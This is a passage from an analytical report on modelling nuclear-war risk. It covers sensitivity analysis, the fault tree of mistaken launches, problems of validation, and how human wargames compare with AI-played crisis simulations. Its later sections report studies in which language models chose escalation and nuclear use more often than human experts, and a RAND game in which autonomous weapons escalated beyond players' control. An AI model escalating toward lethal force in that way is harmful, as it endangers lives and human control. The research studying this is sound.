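The alternative is to draw every input at random from its range, run the model, and repeat thousands of times. But random draws can bunch together. With ten draws, there is a 35 percent chance that none lands in the top tenth of an input's range.

Latin hypercube sampling draws values from every part of each input's range. It divides the range into as many equally likely slices as there will be runs, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of different inputs at random. Most combinations still go untried. With two inputs and ten runs, for example, the sample covers ten of the 100 possible pairs of slices. The method also cannot correct a range that is too narrow.

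Once the runs are done, variance-based sensitivity indices, often called Sobol indices, divide the spread of the results among the inputs. For an input *x* and a result *y*, the first-order index is

*S* = V(E(*y* | *x*)) / V(*y*)

Here V is the variance, a measure of spread, and E(*y* | *x*) is the average result when *x* has a particular value. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the modeller learned the true value of *x*. If *S* is 1, *x* alone determines the result. If the indices of all the inputs add up to less than 1, the rest of the variance comes from inputs acting together.

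### An example with three inputs

Suppose the yearly risk of a mistaken launch is the product of three inputs. As illustrative best estimates, crises happen at a rate of 0.02 a year, a crisis has a 5 percent chance of producing an alarm that nobody explains in time, and a leader has a 0.5 percent chance of firing in response. Multiplying them gives a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year. The true inputs could be higher or lower by factors of 3, 10 and 100 respectively.

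Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so if the inputs are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up. If the three ranges have the same shape on a log scale, each of these variances is proportional to the square of the logarithm of that input's factor.

| Input | Uncertain by a factor of | Logarithm (base 10) | Square | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of crises | 3 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 4% |
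| Chance of an unexplained alarm | 10 | 1 | 1 | 19% |
| Chance that the leader fires | 100 | 2 | 4 | 77% |

If the ranges are bell curves on the log scale, the risk is uncertain by a factor of about 190 either way, from roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 39 million a year. Perfect data on the rate of crises and on alarms would reduce that factor to 100. Narrowing the uncertainty about the leader's decision from a factor of 100 to 10, with no progress on the other two inputs, would reduce it to 31.

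These shares apply to the logarithm of the risk. For the risk itself, if each range covers 95 percent of its bell curve, the first-order index is only 18 percent for the leader's decision and less than 1 percent for the other two inputs together. The remaining 81 percent comes from combinations of inputs, because the risk is very high only when several inputs are high at once. The leader's decision ranks first either way, but a reader who saw only the 18 percent might not think the decision worth studying.

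### What mattered in Barrett's model

Barrett and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling on their fault tree of mistaken launches, then ranked the inputs by rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of the runs by an input's value matches their order by resulting risk. The inputs that mattered most were the decision time for display-level alarms, the number of threat assessment conferences a year, whether the apparent attack came from land-based or submarine missiles, and the chance that leaders would launch. This did not surprise the researchers, because they had built on earlier models in which the same inputs were important.

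The ranking also depends on the ranges the modellers chose. They drew the number of threat conferences from NORAD's yearly counts, so 57 percent of runs assumed no conferences and the rest assumed two a year. But the true rate was not zero, since six conferences took place in seven years. If the rate was steady, that count suggests between 0.3 and 1.9 a year. With that range, the number of conferences would probably have mattered less.

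The modellers assumed an even spread for the chance that leaders would launch in a crisis, which averages 50 percent, but this is only one way to represent ignorance. If every tenfold step from 0.01 percent to 100 percent is equally likely, the average is 11 percent and the median is 1 percent.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, call their choices for three of the inputs on nuclear terrorism "somewhat arbitrary". Each is a probability that could lie anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so the average of their product is 1/8. Splitting the same path into five unknown steps instead of three would have lowered the average to 1/32, so the estimated risk can fall without any new evidence.

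Uncertainty about the terrorism inputs had little effect on the result, which seems reassuring given how arbitrary those inputs are. However, varying them does not test the model's assumption that terrorists do not time an attack to coincide with a crisis.

### Why fewer false alarms seemed to help so little

Barrett and colleagues also scaled down the rates of ordinary false alarms. The risk fell by less than the alarms did because of how the model estimates the chance that a threat assessment conference reaches the president. Because no US conference is known to have done this, the model starts by treating every probability as equally likely and lowers its estimate for each conference that went no further. After *n* such conferences, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2).

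Here is a simplified version for one country over the 37 years from 1975 to 2012.

| Threat conferences a year | Total in 37 years | Estimated chance that one reaches the president | Alarms reaching the president a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74 | 1.3% | 0.026 |
| 1 | 37 | 2.6% | 0.026 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 10.6% | 0.021 |

Halving the number of conferences reduces the values in the last column by only 3 percent before rounding, and cutting the number by 90 percent reduces them by 19 percent. Fewer past alarms mean less evidence that the later checks work, so the model's estimate of the danger from each alarm is higher.

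Because the test applied the lower rate to the past as well as the present, it shows what an analyst would estimate if alarms had always been rarer, not what would happen if a government reduced them. If a government halved its false alarms tomorrow, the record would still include the 74 conferences that ended harmlessly. The estimated chance of an alarm reaching the president would therefore stay at 1.3 percent, and half as many alarms would reach the president. The weak effect comes from the method of estimation and is no reason to doubt the value of better sensors. In the full model, the effect was weaker under the assumption that leaders would fire only in a crisis, but it did not disappear.

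### Results that flip near a threshold

A small error in an input has little effect on the results when the input is far from a threshold. If *m* in the branching model is 0.5, raising it by 1 percent increases the expected number of alert steps by about 1 percent. At 0.9, the same change increases it by about 10 percent, and at 0.99 it multiplies it by 100.

Other results change abruptly when one number changes slightly. One example is the game in which two states each decide whether to automate their launchers. With the same illustrative numbers as before, if the chance *f* of a mistaken war is 0.0019, both automate and each loses 3.8 per crisis. If *f* is 0.0021, neither automates and each loses only 2.

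An average can hide this completely. If the modeller knows only that *f* is between 0 and 0.004, with every value equally likely, the average loss is exactly 2, the same as without automatic launchers. Yet the launchers leave both sides better off in a quarter of that range and both worse off in another quarter, while neither side builds one in the remaining half. The rank correlation between *f* and the loss is only about 0.33, even though *f* alone determines the loss (its Sobol index is 1). Rank correlation works well only when the result keeps moving in one direction as the input rises, so the ranking in Barrett's model could have missed an input with this kind of effect.

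### Looking for conclusions that hold anyway

In the RAND note *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) argues that these difficulties come from using a model to predict when nobody can test its predictions by experiment. He describes a fictional Pentagon project to put every relevant detail of war into a single program. The program grows to millions of lines of code, takes so long to set up that analysts can run only a few cases, and occasionally gives a very different result after a tiny change. Adding detail makes such a model look more realistic without making it more accurate.

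Bankes's alternative is exploratory modelling, in which each run is an experiment on the modeller's assumptions rather than a forecast. Analysts build many small models, vary their structure as well as their numbers, and look for conclusions that hold across all the plausible ones. Sensitivity analysis, often an afterthought, becomes the main result. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) contrasts this with the usual practice of combining everything known into one package for prediction. Bennett, Bankes and Brooks (1997) applied the approach to choosing a mix of weapons.

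In the automation game, let *d* be what a state loses on average when its rival doubts its threats, *W* the cost of a war, and *f* the chance that a state's machine starts one by mistake. A state automates if *fW* is less than *d*, but automation by both leaves both worse off if 2*fW* is greater than *d*. Both states therefore automate and end up worse off whenever *f* is between *d*/(2*W*) and *d*/*W*. The values of *d* and *W* determine where this range lies, but its upper limit is always twice its lower one. If five states automate and a mistake by any machine harms them all, the upper limit is five times the lower one.

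Changing the model's structure weakens this conclusion, because the range of error rates extends down to zero if each state gains what its rival loses. In both versions, some error rates are low enough to tempt each state to automate but high enough to harm them all. That claim is less precise than "a factor of two", but it does not depend on an estimate of how much harm a nuclear war would do.

Exploratory modelling has a weakness too, because someone has to decide which models are plausible. Bankes acknowledges that a complete search is generally impossible and that analysts must use judgement to choose which cases to run. If they include too many models, no conclusion holds across all of them, but if they include too few, the surviving conclusion may only repeat an assumption that the models share.

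### Inputs based on judgement

Recent work on AI and war often takes its inputs from the researchers' own judgement. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* multiplies four of them to represent how a smaller war could become a war between great powers:

rate of smaller wars × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

The researchers rated how AI might change these, using a British intelligence scale that links words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. They say their ratings express confidence about the direction of a change, not its size. They declined to put numbers on the risk of losing control of AI systems, to avoid false precision.

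Stating only the direction of each effect is honest, but it may not show whether their product rises or falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises both involvement and escalation by a fifth and that great powers currently defuse 90 percent of such crises. If that rate falls to 85 percent, the risk more than doubles. If better early-warning tools raise it to 95 percent, the risk falls by 28 percent. A change of five percentage points in the de-escalation rate therefore reverses the conclusion. The Cold War does not settle the true rate, because we cannot tell 95 percent from 99 percent using a record of zero escalations unless it includes many dangerous cases.

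Other estimates of nuclear risk have the same problem. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* reports that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. It adds that analysts often do not know whether a measure such as reducing arsenals would make war more or less likely.

Researchers can measure some inputs directly. One small project, planned to start in September 2026, aims to build an open test environment where two AI agents bargain and handle crises, so that models of delegation can use observed rates instead of guesses. Measuring language models is fairly easy because researchers can ask them the same question thousands of times. If a model chooses nuclear use 2 percent of the time, about 19,000 independent answers would be enough to estimate that rate to within 0.2 percentage points. The choice of scenario can matter far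 more than the number of answers. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, added sentences alone changed DeepSeek's nuclear share by 8 points.

Modellers have almost no real decisions by human leaders to count. Barrett and colleagues put the average chance of a launch after a false alarm in calm times at one third, based on a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Under their method, a second false alarm without a launch would lower that average only to one quarter.

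## Can these models be checked against anything real?

Modellers first calibrate a model by setting its parameters so that its output matches observed data. They then validate it by testing whether its output also matches cases they did not use to build it. For example, an analyst could choose a mean resolution time that fits the missile-warning alarms of 1979, then see whether the model predicts how long the alarms of 1980 lasted.

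*Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) describes four levels of agreement with reality. A Level 0 model is a caricature. A Level 1 model reproduces large-scale patterns qualitatively, a Level 2 model reproduces them quantitatively, and a Level 3 model also matches the behaviour of individual actors. Economics journals generally expect at least Level 1. Market modellers can aim higher because exchanges record every trade. Most crisis models, including the one of two drone patrols on a border, are at Level 0.

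### Many settings can fit the same record

A model's match to known data is weak evidence for it if many different settings match equally well. *Incorporating additional evidence as prior information to resolve non-identifiability* (2024), a tutorial on disease models, gives a simple example. If the only data are the numbers of people ill at each time, a disease that progresses and clears up quickly can look the same as one that does both slowly.

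The branching model of mutual alerts has the same problem, because different combinations of replies (*k*), reaction delay (*w*) and cancellation time (*y*) can give the same *m*, the average number of further steps that each alert step triggers. If a long record of incidents showed *m* to be exactly 0.5, both illustrative settings below would fit perfectly.

| | *k* | *w* | *y* | *m* now | *m* if reactions become twice as fast |
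|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 3 | 10 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| Setting B | 0.6 | 10 minutes | 55 minutes | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Under setting A, halving the delay creates a 34 percent chance that one alert step leads to a runaway, but under setting B it has almost no effect. An analyst cannot use the record of past incidents to determine which result to expect, because the settings' predictions differ only for a change that hasn't happened.

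Better data don't always solve this. In *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026), climate researchers generated artificial observations from a model whose true settings they knew, then looked for the settings that fitted best. Most of the best fits were far from the true values for most settings, even after the researchers added data on changes over time and with height. *Alleviating Non-identifiability* (2024) finds the same difficulty in simulated financial markets, using a flash crash as its example. It adds that what-if tests often concern events that never happened, so there is no real outcome to compare them with.

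The measure of fit matters too. Fagiolo and colleagues report a test that treated each of nine statistical processes in turn as the "real" one and used each measure to identify it among the nine. Comparing averages identified the right process 44 percent of the time, comparing variances 22 percent, and a newer measure that compares patterns of movement over time 88 percent. Models of nuclear war can be checked against only one outcome, the absence of nuclear war since 1945.

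### What the absence of nuclear war shows

If nuclear wars occur at a constant average rate *r* per year, the chance of none in 75 years is exp(−75*r*).

| Rate per year | Chance of 75 years without a war |
|---|---|
| 4% | 5% |
| 2% | 22% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The record therefore excludes a constant annual rate above about 4 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It does little to distinguish between lower rates. Someone who began by thinking 2 percent and 0.1 percent equally likely would now favour the lower rate by about four to one, although the rates differ by a factor of twenty. Excluding a rate of 1 percent would take 300 years of peace, and excluding 0.1 percent would take 3,000.

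Barrett and colleagues ran this test on their fault tree of mistaken launches. The warning procedures in their model were in place from 1975 to 2012, and 37 years without a mistaken launch gives an upper limit of 8 percent a year. Their mean estimate of 2 percent is well below that limit. They concede that many readers will find 8 percent too high a limit to say much about whether the model is valid. The top of their 90 percent range, 7 percent a year, would also have passed. A version in which a machine fires on every alarm that reaches the president's level would pass too, with a mean of about 5 percent, so the test cannot distinguish a world with automatic launchers from one without them.

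A constant rate is also a doubtful assumption if most of the danger comes in crises. If the Cuban missile crisis is the only relevant case, the record rules out only a chance of war above 95 percent per crisis. With three such crises, it rules out a chance above 63 percent.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives further reasons not to estimate the probability of nuclear war from the historical record. The United States used nuclear weapons in 1945, when no other country had any, so that case is weak evidence about wars between nuclear powers. The danger also changes from year to year with politics. And a large enough war would have left few people to study the record, so the long peace we observe is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. This last argument applies only to the worst wars, since historians would have survived a limited nuclear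 exchange.

### Near misses

Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, perhaps the largest such collection at the time. These incidents can lower the upper limit on the annual probability of war only if someone judges how close each one came. Without those judgments, 60 incidents and no war give a 95 percent upper limit of about 5 percent per incident. At 60 incidents in 72 years, that is about 4 percent a year, almost the same limit as the absence of war gives on its own.

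Baum and colleagues decline to make that judgement because experts disagree. They cite Patricia Lewis and co-authors, who argue that many incidents came quite close to war, and Bruno Tertrais, who argues that none has since 1945. Experts also disagree about basic facts. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the commander ordered the torpedo readied and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In others, Arkhipov only helped calm the commander, and the submarine never came close to firing.

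Podvig raises similar doubts about the Norwegian rocket of January 1995, which Baum and colleagues say nearly led to a Russian launch. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear command terminal during the incident. Podvig found no knowledgeable, disinterested source who confirmed this, but he did find some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin a day later. Even if Yeltsin had used it, he and his commanders could have sent only the preliminary command that makes a launch order possible under the standard procedure.

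Without the 1995 incident, the fault tree's average chance of a launch in calm times goes back up from one third to one half, and the mean risk rises from about 2 percent a year to about 2.5 percent. So under this method, learning that an incident was less dangerous than people thought raises the estimated risk. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure lowers the estimate. If Russia still waits for nuclear explosions before launching, a false alarm there almost never leads to war, and removing the Russian half of the model cuts the mean risk from 2.5 percent a year to about 1.25 percent.

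### Did Soviet systems behave like American ones?

Barrett and colleagues assumed that Soviet false alarms resembled American ones. Podvig's working paper supports this for the kinds of error but not for the response to them. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran its computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how it worked, without telling headquarters. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. An army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed. The following year, NORAD made much the same mistake with its own test data.

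Soviet alarms may have travelled further up the chain of command, though. Podvig cites accounts that they reached the General Staff fairly regularly, whereas the Americans held only six threat assessment conferences in seven years. Soviet operators knew that their warning system was unreliable and tended to discount it. They also expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, which made a sudden alarm easier to dismiss. A model of Soviet behaviour based on American data could therefore underestimate how often alarms reached senior levels and overestimate how seriously the Soviets took them.

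A false order in the mid-1970s came close to being an experiment. A technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. If the centres decided independently, this result suggests that between 0.1 and 17 percent of such centres would follow a false order. An automatic system would have put all of them on alert. But this was a single order, and the centres may have consulted one another.

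Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, despite the shortage of documents. He doesn't have the same confidence about minor alarms, which a modeller would need to count to estimate a rate.

### Checking the parts

Economists distinguish checking a model's output from checking its inputs, such as the rules its actors follow. Output checks are nearly useless for nuclear war, but many inputs describe events that happen often. Barrett and colleagues suggest that checking individual assumptions may be more productive than testing their final estimate. They give the example of their assumption that the time needed to explain an alarm follows an exponential distribution.

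The US military could easily test whether the durations follow an exponential distribution if its files record how long each display conference lasted. With a mean of 2 minutes, the exponential distribution implies that about 8 of the 1,152 display conferences Sennott counted lasted more than 10 minutes. In the illustrative mixture where 5 percent of alarms take 20 minutes on average, about 35 would have.

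| Claim in a model | Possible test | What the test would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of false alarms a year | Warning centres' logs | The rate in a crisis |
| Time needed to explain an alarm | The same logs | Alarms unlike any so far |
| How often a drone mistakes a flash for a launch | Trials on a range | Deception by an enemy |
| Whether officers obey a mistaken order | Unannounced drills | Behaviour under real attack |
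| Loop gain between two rival forces | Joint trials, which rivals are unlikely to hold | Rules that either side hides or changes |
| Chance that a leader fires on a false alarm | None that would be realistic | Almost everything |
| Yearly probability of nuclear war | Centuries of records | Whether the future resembles the past |

The claims at the top of the table can be tested, but the evidence is often secret. Those at the bottom would be untestable even if governments published everything. Automation moves one item up the table, the response to false alarms, because engineers can run a launch program through a thousand of them, which nobody can do with a president. The results would cover only the alarms the testers thought of, but that is still far more than anyone knows about how a leader would respond.

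### Second models and expert opinion

When modellers have no real outcomes to compare with their results, they use other checks. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) lists asking experts whether the results look right, comparing them with another model, trying extreme inputs, and comparing the simulation with a mathematical version. The last two mostly catch programming errors. If setting the chance of a launch to zero still produces wars, the code is wrong, but passing that test doesn't show that the model reflects how real leaders behave.

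Barrett and colleagues compared their result with a 2008 estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman, who put the failure rate of deterrence at around 1 percent a year. This is close to their median of 0.9 percent, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hellman's figure covers every route to nuclear war, theirs covers only mistaken warnings, and they took their rate of crises from him. Hellman also estimated the risk from one route in detail, a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis. He multiplied 0.06 triggering events a year by a one-third chance of a crisis, a 10 to 50 percent chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon, and a 10 to 50 percent chance of full-scale war after that, which gives between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. There are some historical data for the first two numbers but none for the last two, which account for the whole range.

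Expert judgement is an imperfect check. RAND's reviewers disagreed about whether its simulated Soviet leader was realistic. The fault tree's terrorism estimates come from a 2005 survey in which Senator Richard Lugar's office asked security experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and Barrett and colleagues suspected that the survey's design had pushed the answers upwards. No attack occurred in those ten years, which shows that the 100 percent answers were wrong but is only weak evidence against an answer of 5 percent.

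### Should unchecked models inform policy?

Baum and colleagues think a model can be useful without numbers. Hellman's four-step chain, for example, shows that a government could reduce the risk of nuclear war at any step, such as by preventing triggering events or by keeping them from growing into crises. But Baum and colleagues refuse to estimate the total probability of nuclear war, because doing so now would require considerable guesswork and the answer would probably be badly wrong. Barrett and colleagues do publish estimates, but advise readers to give more weight to ranges and overall trends than to specific values.

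The best argument for using such models is that governments have to choose a policy anyway. An official who keeps missiles on alert is already relying on a belief about how often alarms mislead leaders, and nobody has validated that belief either. A model at least puts the belief in writing, where others can criticise it. But there is a worry that people will trust a number from a simulation more than a hunch, even when the number is based on the modeller's own hunch. A reader who sees "2 percent a year" may not learn that half of that figure depends on treating one disputed incident as evidence.

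Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007), in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, report a test that an anonymous referee suggested. A model is good enough for a given policy question if every version that fits the data gives the same answer. In the alert example above, the model fails this test for the question "is it safe to halve the reaction time?" because settings A and B fit equally well but give different answers. It passes for the question "would a longer delay before reacting reduce the spread of false alerts?" because a larger *w* lowers *m* in both. The result depends on which versions the modeller thinks to include. A version in which a slow reply makes the other side more aggressive might also fit the record, and would give a different answer.

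In *Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, Moss (2008) argues about standards by placing models on a spectrum from theory-driven to evidence-driven. Crisis models are close to the theory-driven end. It seems fair to hold them to a lower standard as descriptions, provided that governments also rely on them less for forecasts.

How accurate a model must be depends on the question. Baum and colleagues list several policy choices that depend on the probability of nuclear war. To decide which of two safety measures works better, a government needs only their relative effects. In the fault tree, moving both countries' submarines away from each other's coasts reduces risk more than keeping forces on lower alert half the time, whether or not leaders might fire in calm periods. To decide how much to spend on either measure, the government needs the absolute risk.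 A measure that halves the risk prevents one war every hundred years on average if the risk is 2 percent a year, and one every two thousand years if it is 0.1 percent. Choosing an alert level is harder still, because high alert may deter a deliberate attack while making a mistaken launch more likely. A model of false alarms covers only the second effect, so its results could favor lowering the alert level even if that made war more likely overall.

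## What can computed crises show that human-played games cannot, and the reverse?

Wargames are the other main way to study crises that have never happened. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes them as a way to draw out human judgement under pressure. Players bring habits and a tolerance for risk that an interview might not reveal, and they can explain their choices afterwards. A simulation contains none of this unless the modeller puts it in. But wargames are slow and expensive, so researchers rarely run the same one many times.

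### How many games it takes to see a rare outcome

Suppose a crisis ends in nuclear use one time in a hundred. The chance that *n* independent runs all miss that outcome is 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5 percent at 299 runs. A researcher therefore needs 299 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing nuclear use at least once.

Few human-played series include nearly that many games. For *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) played a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

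| Games played | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 outcome | How common an outcome must be for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 78% |
| 24 | 21% | 12% |
| 48 | 38% | 6% |
| 299 | 95% | 1% |

Estimating how often a rare outcome occurs takes far more runs than seeing it once. If it occurs in three of 299 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 3 percent. A researcher needs about 2,300 runs under each set of rules to reliably detect a rule change that raises the rate from 1 to 2 percent.

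League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, say that AI players allow hundreds of games in hours, compared with dozens over months for people. They also warn that every copy of a language model has the same biases, which repeated runs cannot reveal. Suppose leaders would use nuclear weapons in 1 percent of crises and a model does so in 5 percent. Ten thousand runs of the model would put the rate between about 4.6 and 5.4 percent, a narrow range that excludes the leaders' rate. If human players behaved as leaders would, 24 games would most likely include no nuclear use, and the researchers could conclude only that the rate was probably below 12 percent.

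Speed is another advantage of computation. If the two sides exchanged fire every 10 seconds and a team took 20 minutes to discuss each exchange, half an hour of fighting would take 60 hours to play. Designers of human-played games therefore have to let a rule or an umpire settle the fast part and show the players the result.

### Changing one factor at a time

A programmer can rerun a simulated crisis with the same random draws and change one input, so any difference in the outcome comes from that input. Jensen and colleagues turned their 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by swapping the country and adding sentences. At five minutes per prompt, one person would need about 99 eight-hour days to answer them all once.

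Human-played games can also be controlled experiments. War on the Rocks describes a set of nearly identical wargames in which an aircraft is shot down. Some players learned that it was a drone and others that it had a crew, and the drone games escalated less. Because players differ from group to group, this method needs many groups to distinguish a modest effect from chance.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two exercises its researchers ran in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival. Only half knew how far the rival had built AI into its forces. The rival followed a script that escalated the crisis regardless of what the players did.

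The two groups did not differ significantly in overall strategy, choice of targets or estimates of nuclear risk. In the first round, 60 percent of the uninformed group's choices were mid-level probes, compared with 36 percent of the informed group's, but the overall test of severity showed no significant difference. The one significant result came in the third round, after widespread conventional strikes, when the uninformed group hit back harder while staying below the nuclear threshold.

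A game with 29 players is too small to support CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. With about 14 players in each group, a test would reliably detect only a difference of 45 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a large effect. The researchers call for more players, and for more who are not American.

### RAND's wargame with autonomous systems

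The best-known finding on automation from a human-played game is in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the game, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all sides had autonomous weapons. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could cause escalation at machine speed.

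They had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. Instead the fighting went on until people died, and Wong says it "was a different game after that". The machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage, and the report attributes inadvertent escalation to their speed. It also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. This fits the drone experiment, since a state that loses less when an aircraft goes down also risks less by sending it.

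Yet the game's designers chose how fast and aggressive its machines were. A single game also provides no comparison with slower machines. The researchers' conclusion that speed caused the escalation is therefore an interpretation of what they watched, though a plausible one.

A model could test that interpretation. Suppose each exchange of fire has a 1 percent chance of killing someone, and officials can stop the machines after ten minutes. With one exchange a minute, the chance that someone dies in that time is about 10 percent. With one every 10 seconds, it is about 45 percent. A modeller could then compare slowing the exchanges with making the software less aggressive at the same speed, to see which change prevents more deaths.

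The players signalled resolve by changing their machines' autonomy settings, which were meant for controlling weapons. The model could not have predicted this. A modeller who had thought of it could add it to the rules, but would still have to guess how the other side would interpret the signal. A modeller could also make retaliation stronger after the first death, but only human players can show how much stronger, and this game provides only one example.

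Machines would probably be worse than people at reading signals of restraint. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the wargame report, argues in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a weapon programmed to exploit every opening might treat an enemy's restraint as a chance to attack. This is an argument, not a result of the game, but a simulation could easily test it because the weapon's rule would be on record.

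### Options, overrides and refusals

Human players also propose moves that a designer did not list. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution about preventing collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused to sign them, or signed and then broke them. A model that offered each state only "agree" or "refuse" would have left this option out. Language models can also write their own moves, so only some simulations are limited to a fixed list.

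Wargames are weaker evidence about whether someone would override a machine or refuse an order. A player who disobeys risks nothing, and League and Dawson point out that games push players towards action more than real life does. The Soviet command centres that ignored a false order in the 1970s are better evidence of refusal than any game. Still, some reluctance seems to carry over into play. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites a history by J. R. Emery, who found that when the US military tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but included more nuclear use.

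### People and language models in the same crisis

Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a game about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, then had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same game. All three models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Each game had two moves and 21 possible actions. In the first move, each team set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon against a crowd of Chinese militia boats near an American carrier group. Before the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, it misfired, and there were Chinese casualties. The team then had to plan a response. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each model.

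| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts | Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first one |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 86% |

The oldest model matched the experts on the most actions, but it was also the most likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Adding the president's priorities to its briefing made it fire more often, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Counting matches gives every action equal weight, although firing on a boat matters more than raising defence production. A match also means only that the researchers found no significant difference. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a model could choose an action about 15 percentage points more often than the experts and still count as a match.

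All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but the two newer ones were also readier to let the AI weapon choose targets. The experts and all three models changed their responses when China's behaviour changed, but the weapon's accuracy made little difference to any of them. A researcher studying only those two effects could have used a model and reached the same conclusions.

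The simulated players' discussions resembled the experts' much less than their decisions did. They made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to debate, a pattern the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. The models therefore reproduced some of the experts' decisions but not the way a group of different people reaches one, and that process is much of the reason to run a wargame.

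A newer comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), put people and models including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok through the same geopolitical scenarios. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and Mistral's model escalated the most. People escalated too, and were in the middle of the range. This suggests that some of the escalation in studies without human players comes from the scenarios, which would lead people to escalate too.

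The models resembled people most in political decisions, where both mostly favoured diplomacy and coordination. In economic decisions, ChatGPT and Gemini, like people, preferred to align policy with partners, while Claude, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards sanctions and supply-chain measures. So whether a model can stand in for people depends on the model and the kind of decision.

The set-up can matter as much as the model. League and Dawson had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear states, and the players found ways out of the crisis even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use followed only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Payne's models reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes in almost every game. League and Dawson ran each of their three versions only a few times, and say they cannot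 tell whether the players' goals or their freedom to write their own moves made the difference. A few hundred runs of one model would probably settle the question.

### Using human games to write the rules

Researchers could combine the two methods by watching people play, turning their choices into decision rules with some randomness, and running those rules thousands of times. When the simulation reached a situation that no team had faced, such as a rare path to war, they would start the next human game there to see how real players respond.

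Suppose 48 teams each lose a drone and ten of them, or 21 percent, escalate. If every escalation leaves four opposing commanders facing the same choice, each escalation leads to an average of 0.83 more, and every chain eventually dies out. But ten teams out of 48 is also consistent with a true share as high as 35 percent. Each escalation would then lead to an average of 1.4 more, and a chain would have a 63 percent chance of never dying out. If the same share of 480 teams escalated, even the highest plausible true share would lead to just under one more per escalation. The simulation is mainly useful here for working out how many more people researchers need to observe, and which decision to observe.

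Existing combined designs cover parts of this cycle. They put people and programs in the same game but don't carry rules from one to the other. RAND's automated games of the 1980s could mix people and programs, but Bennett and Davis (1984), in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, found it hard to use the two together effectively. The Naval Postgraduate School's *LITMUS Wargame Executive Summary* (2019) describes players who control ships and aircraft inside an agent-based combat simulation. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports a November 2025 game in which NATO defence attachés took part and an AI system acted as the adversary.

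Lamparth and colleagues came closest to doing so. They drew their simulated players' backgrounds from the first 107 human participants but used the models to generate the decisions, and the backgrounds had no effect. They then compared the results with what the experts had done, a check most simulations lack. None of these studies fits rules to people's choices and then tests them on a new group of players. The drone experiment may be the best place to start, because it isolates a single decision that a modeller could put directly into a rule.
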